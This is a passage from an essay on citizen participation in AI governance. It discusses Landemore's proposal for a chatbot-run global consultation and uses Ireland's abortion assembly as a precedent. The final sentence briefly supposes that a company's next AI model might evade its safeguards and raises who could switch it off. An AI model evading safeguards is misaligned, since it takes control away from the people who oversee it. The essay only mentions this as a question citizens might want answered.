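Defenders of participation can reply that people don't always limit themselves to the questions they are asked. The American organizers wanted to learn which risks to design tests for, but participants cared more about who would govern AI, so the organizers widened their recommendations. Landemore makes a more general reply in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes a quick worldwide consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, followed by slower deliberations that could overrule it. She concedes that the first results would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations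 corrected this. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and Hubinger's forecast covers only ten years.

Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is a more encouraging precedent. Parliament chose the subject, but the members recommended a bigger change than many politicians had expected, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved removing the constitutional ban. The assembly had influence because politicians took up its recommendation and held a referendum. An assembly on AI would need a similar route to a decision, and permission to ask for a different question. If asked for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, its members might prefer to know the chance that a particular company's next model will evade its safeguards, and who would have the power to switch it off.
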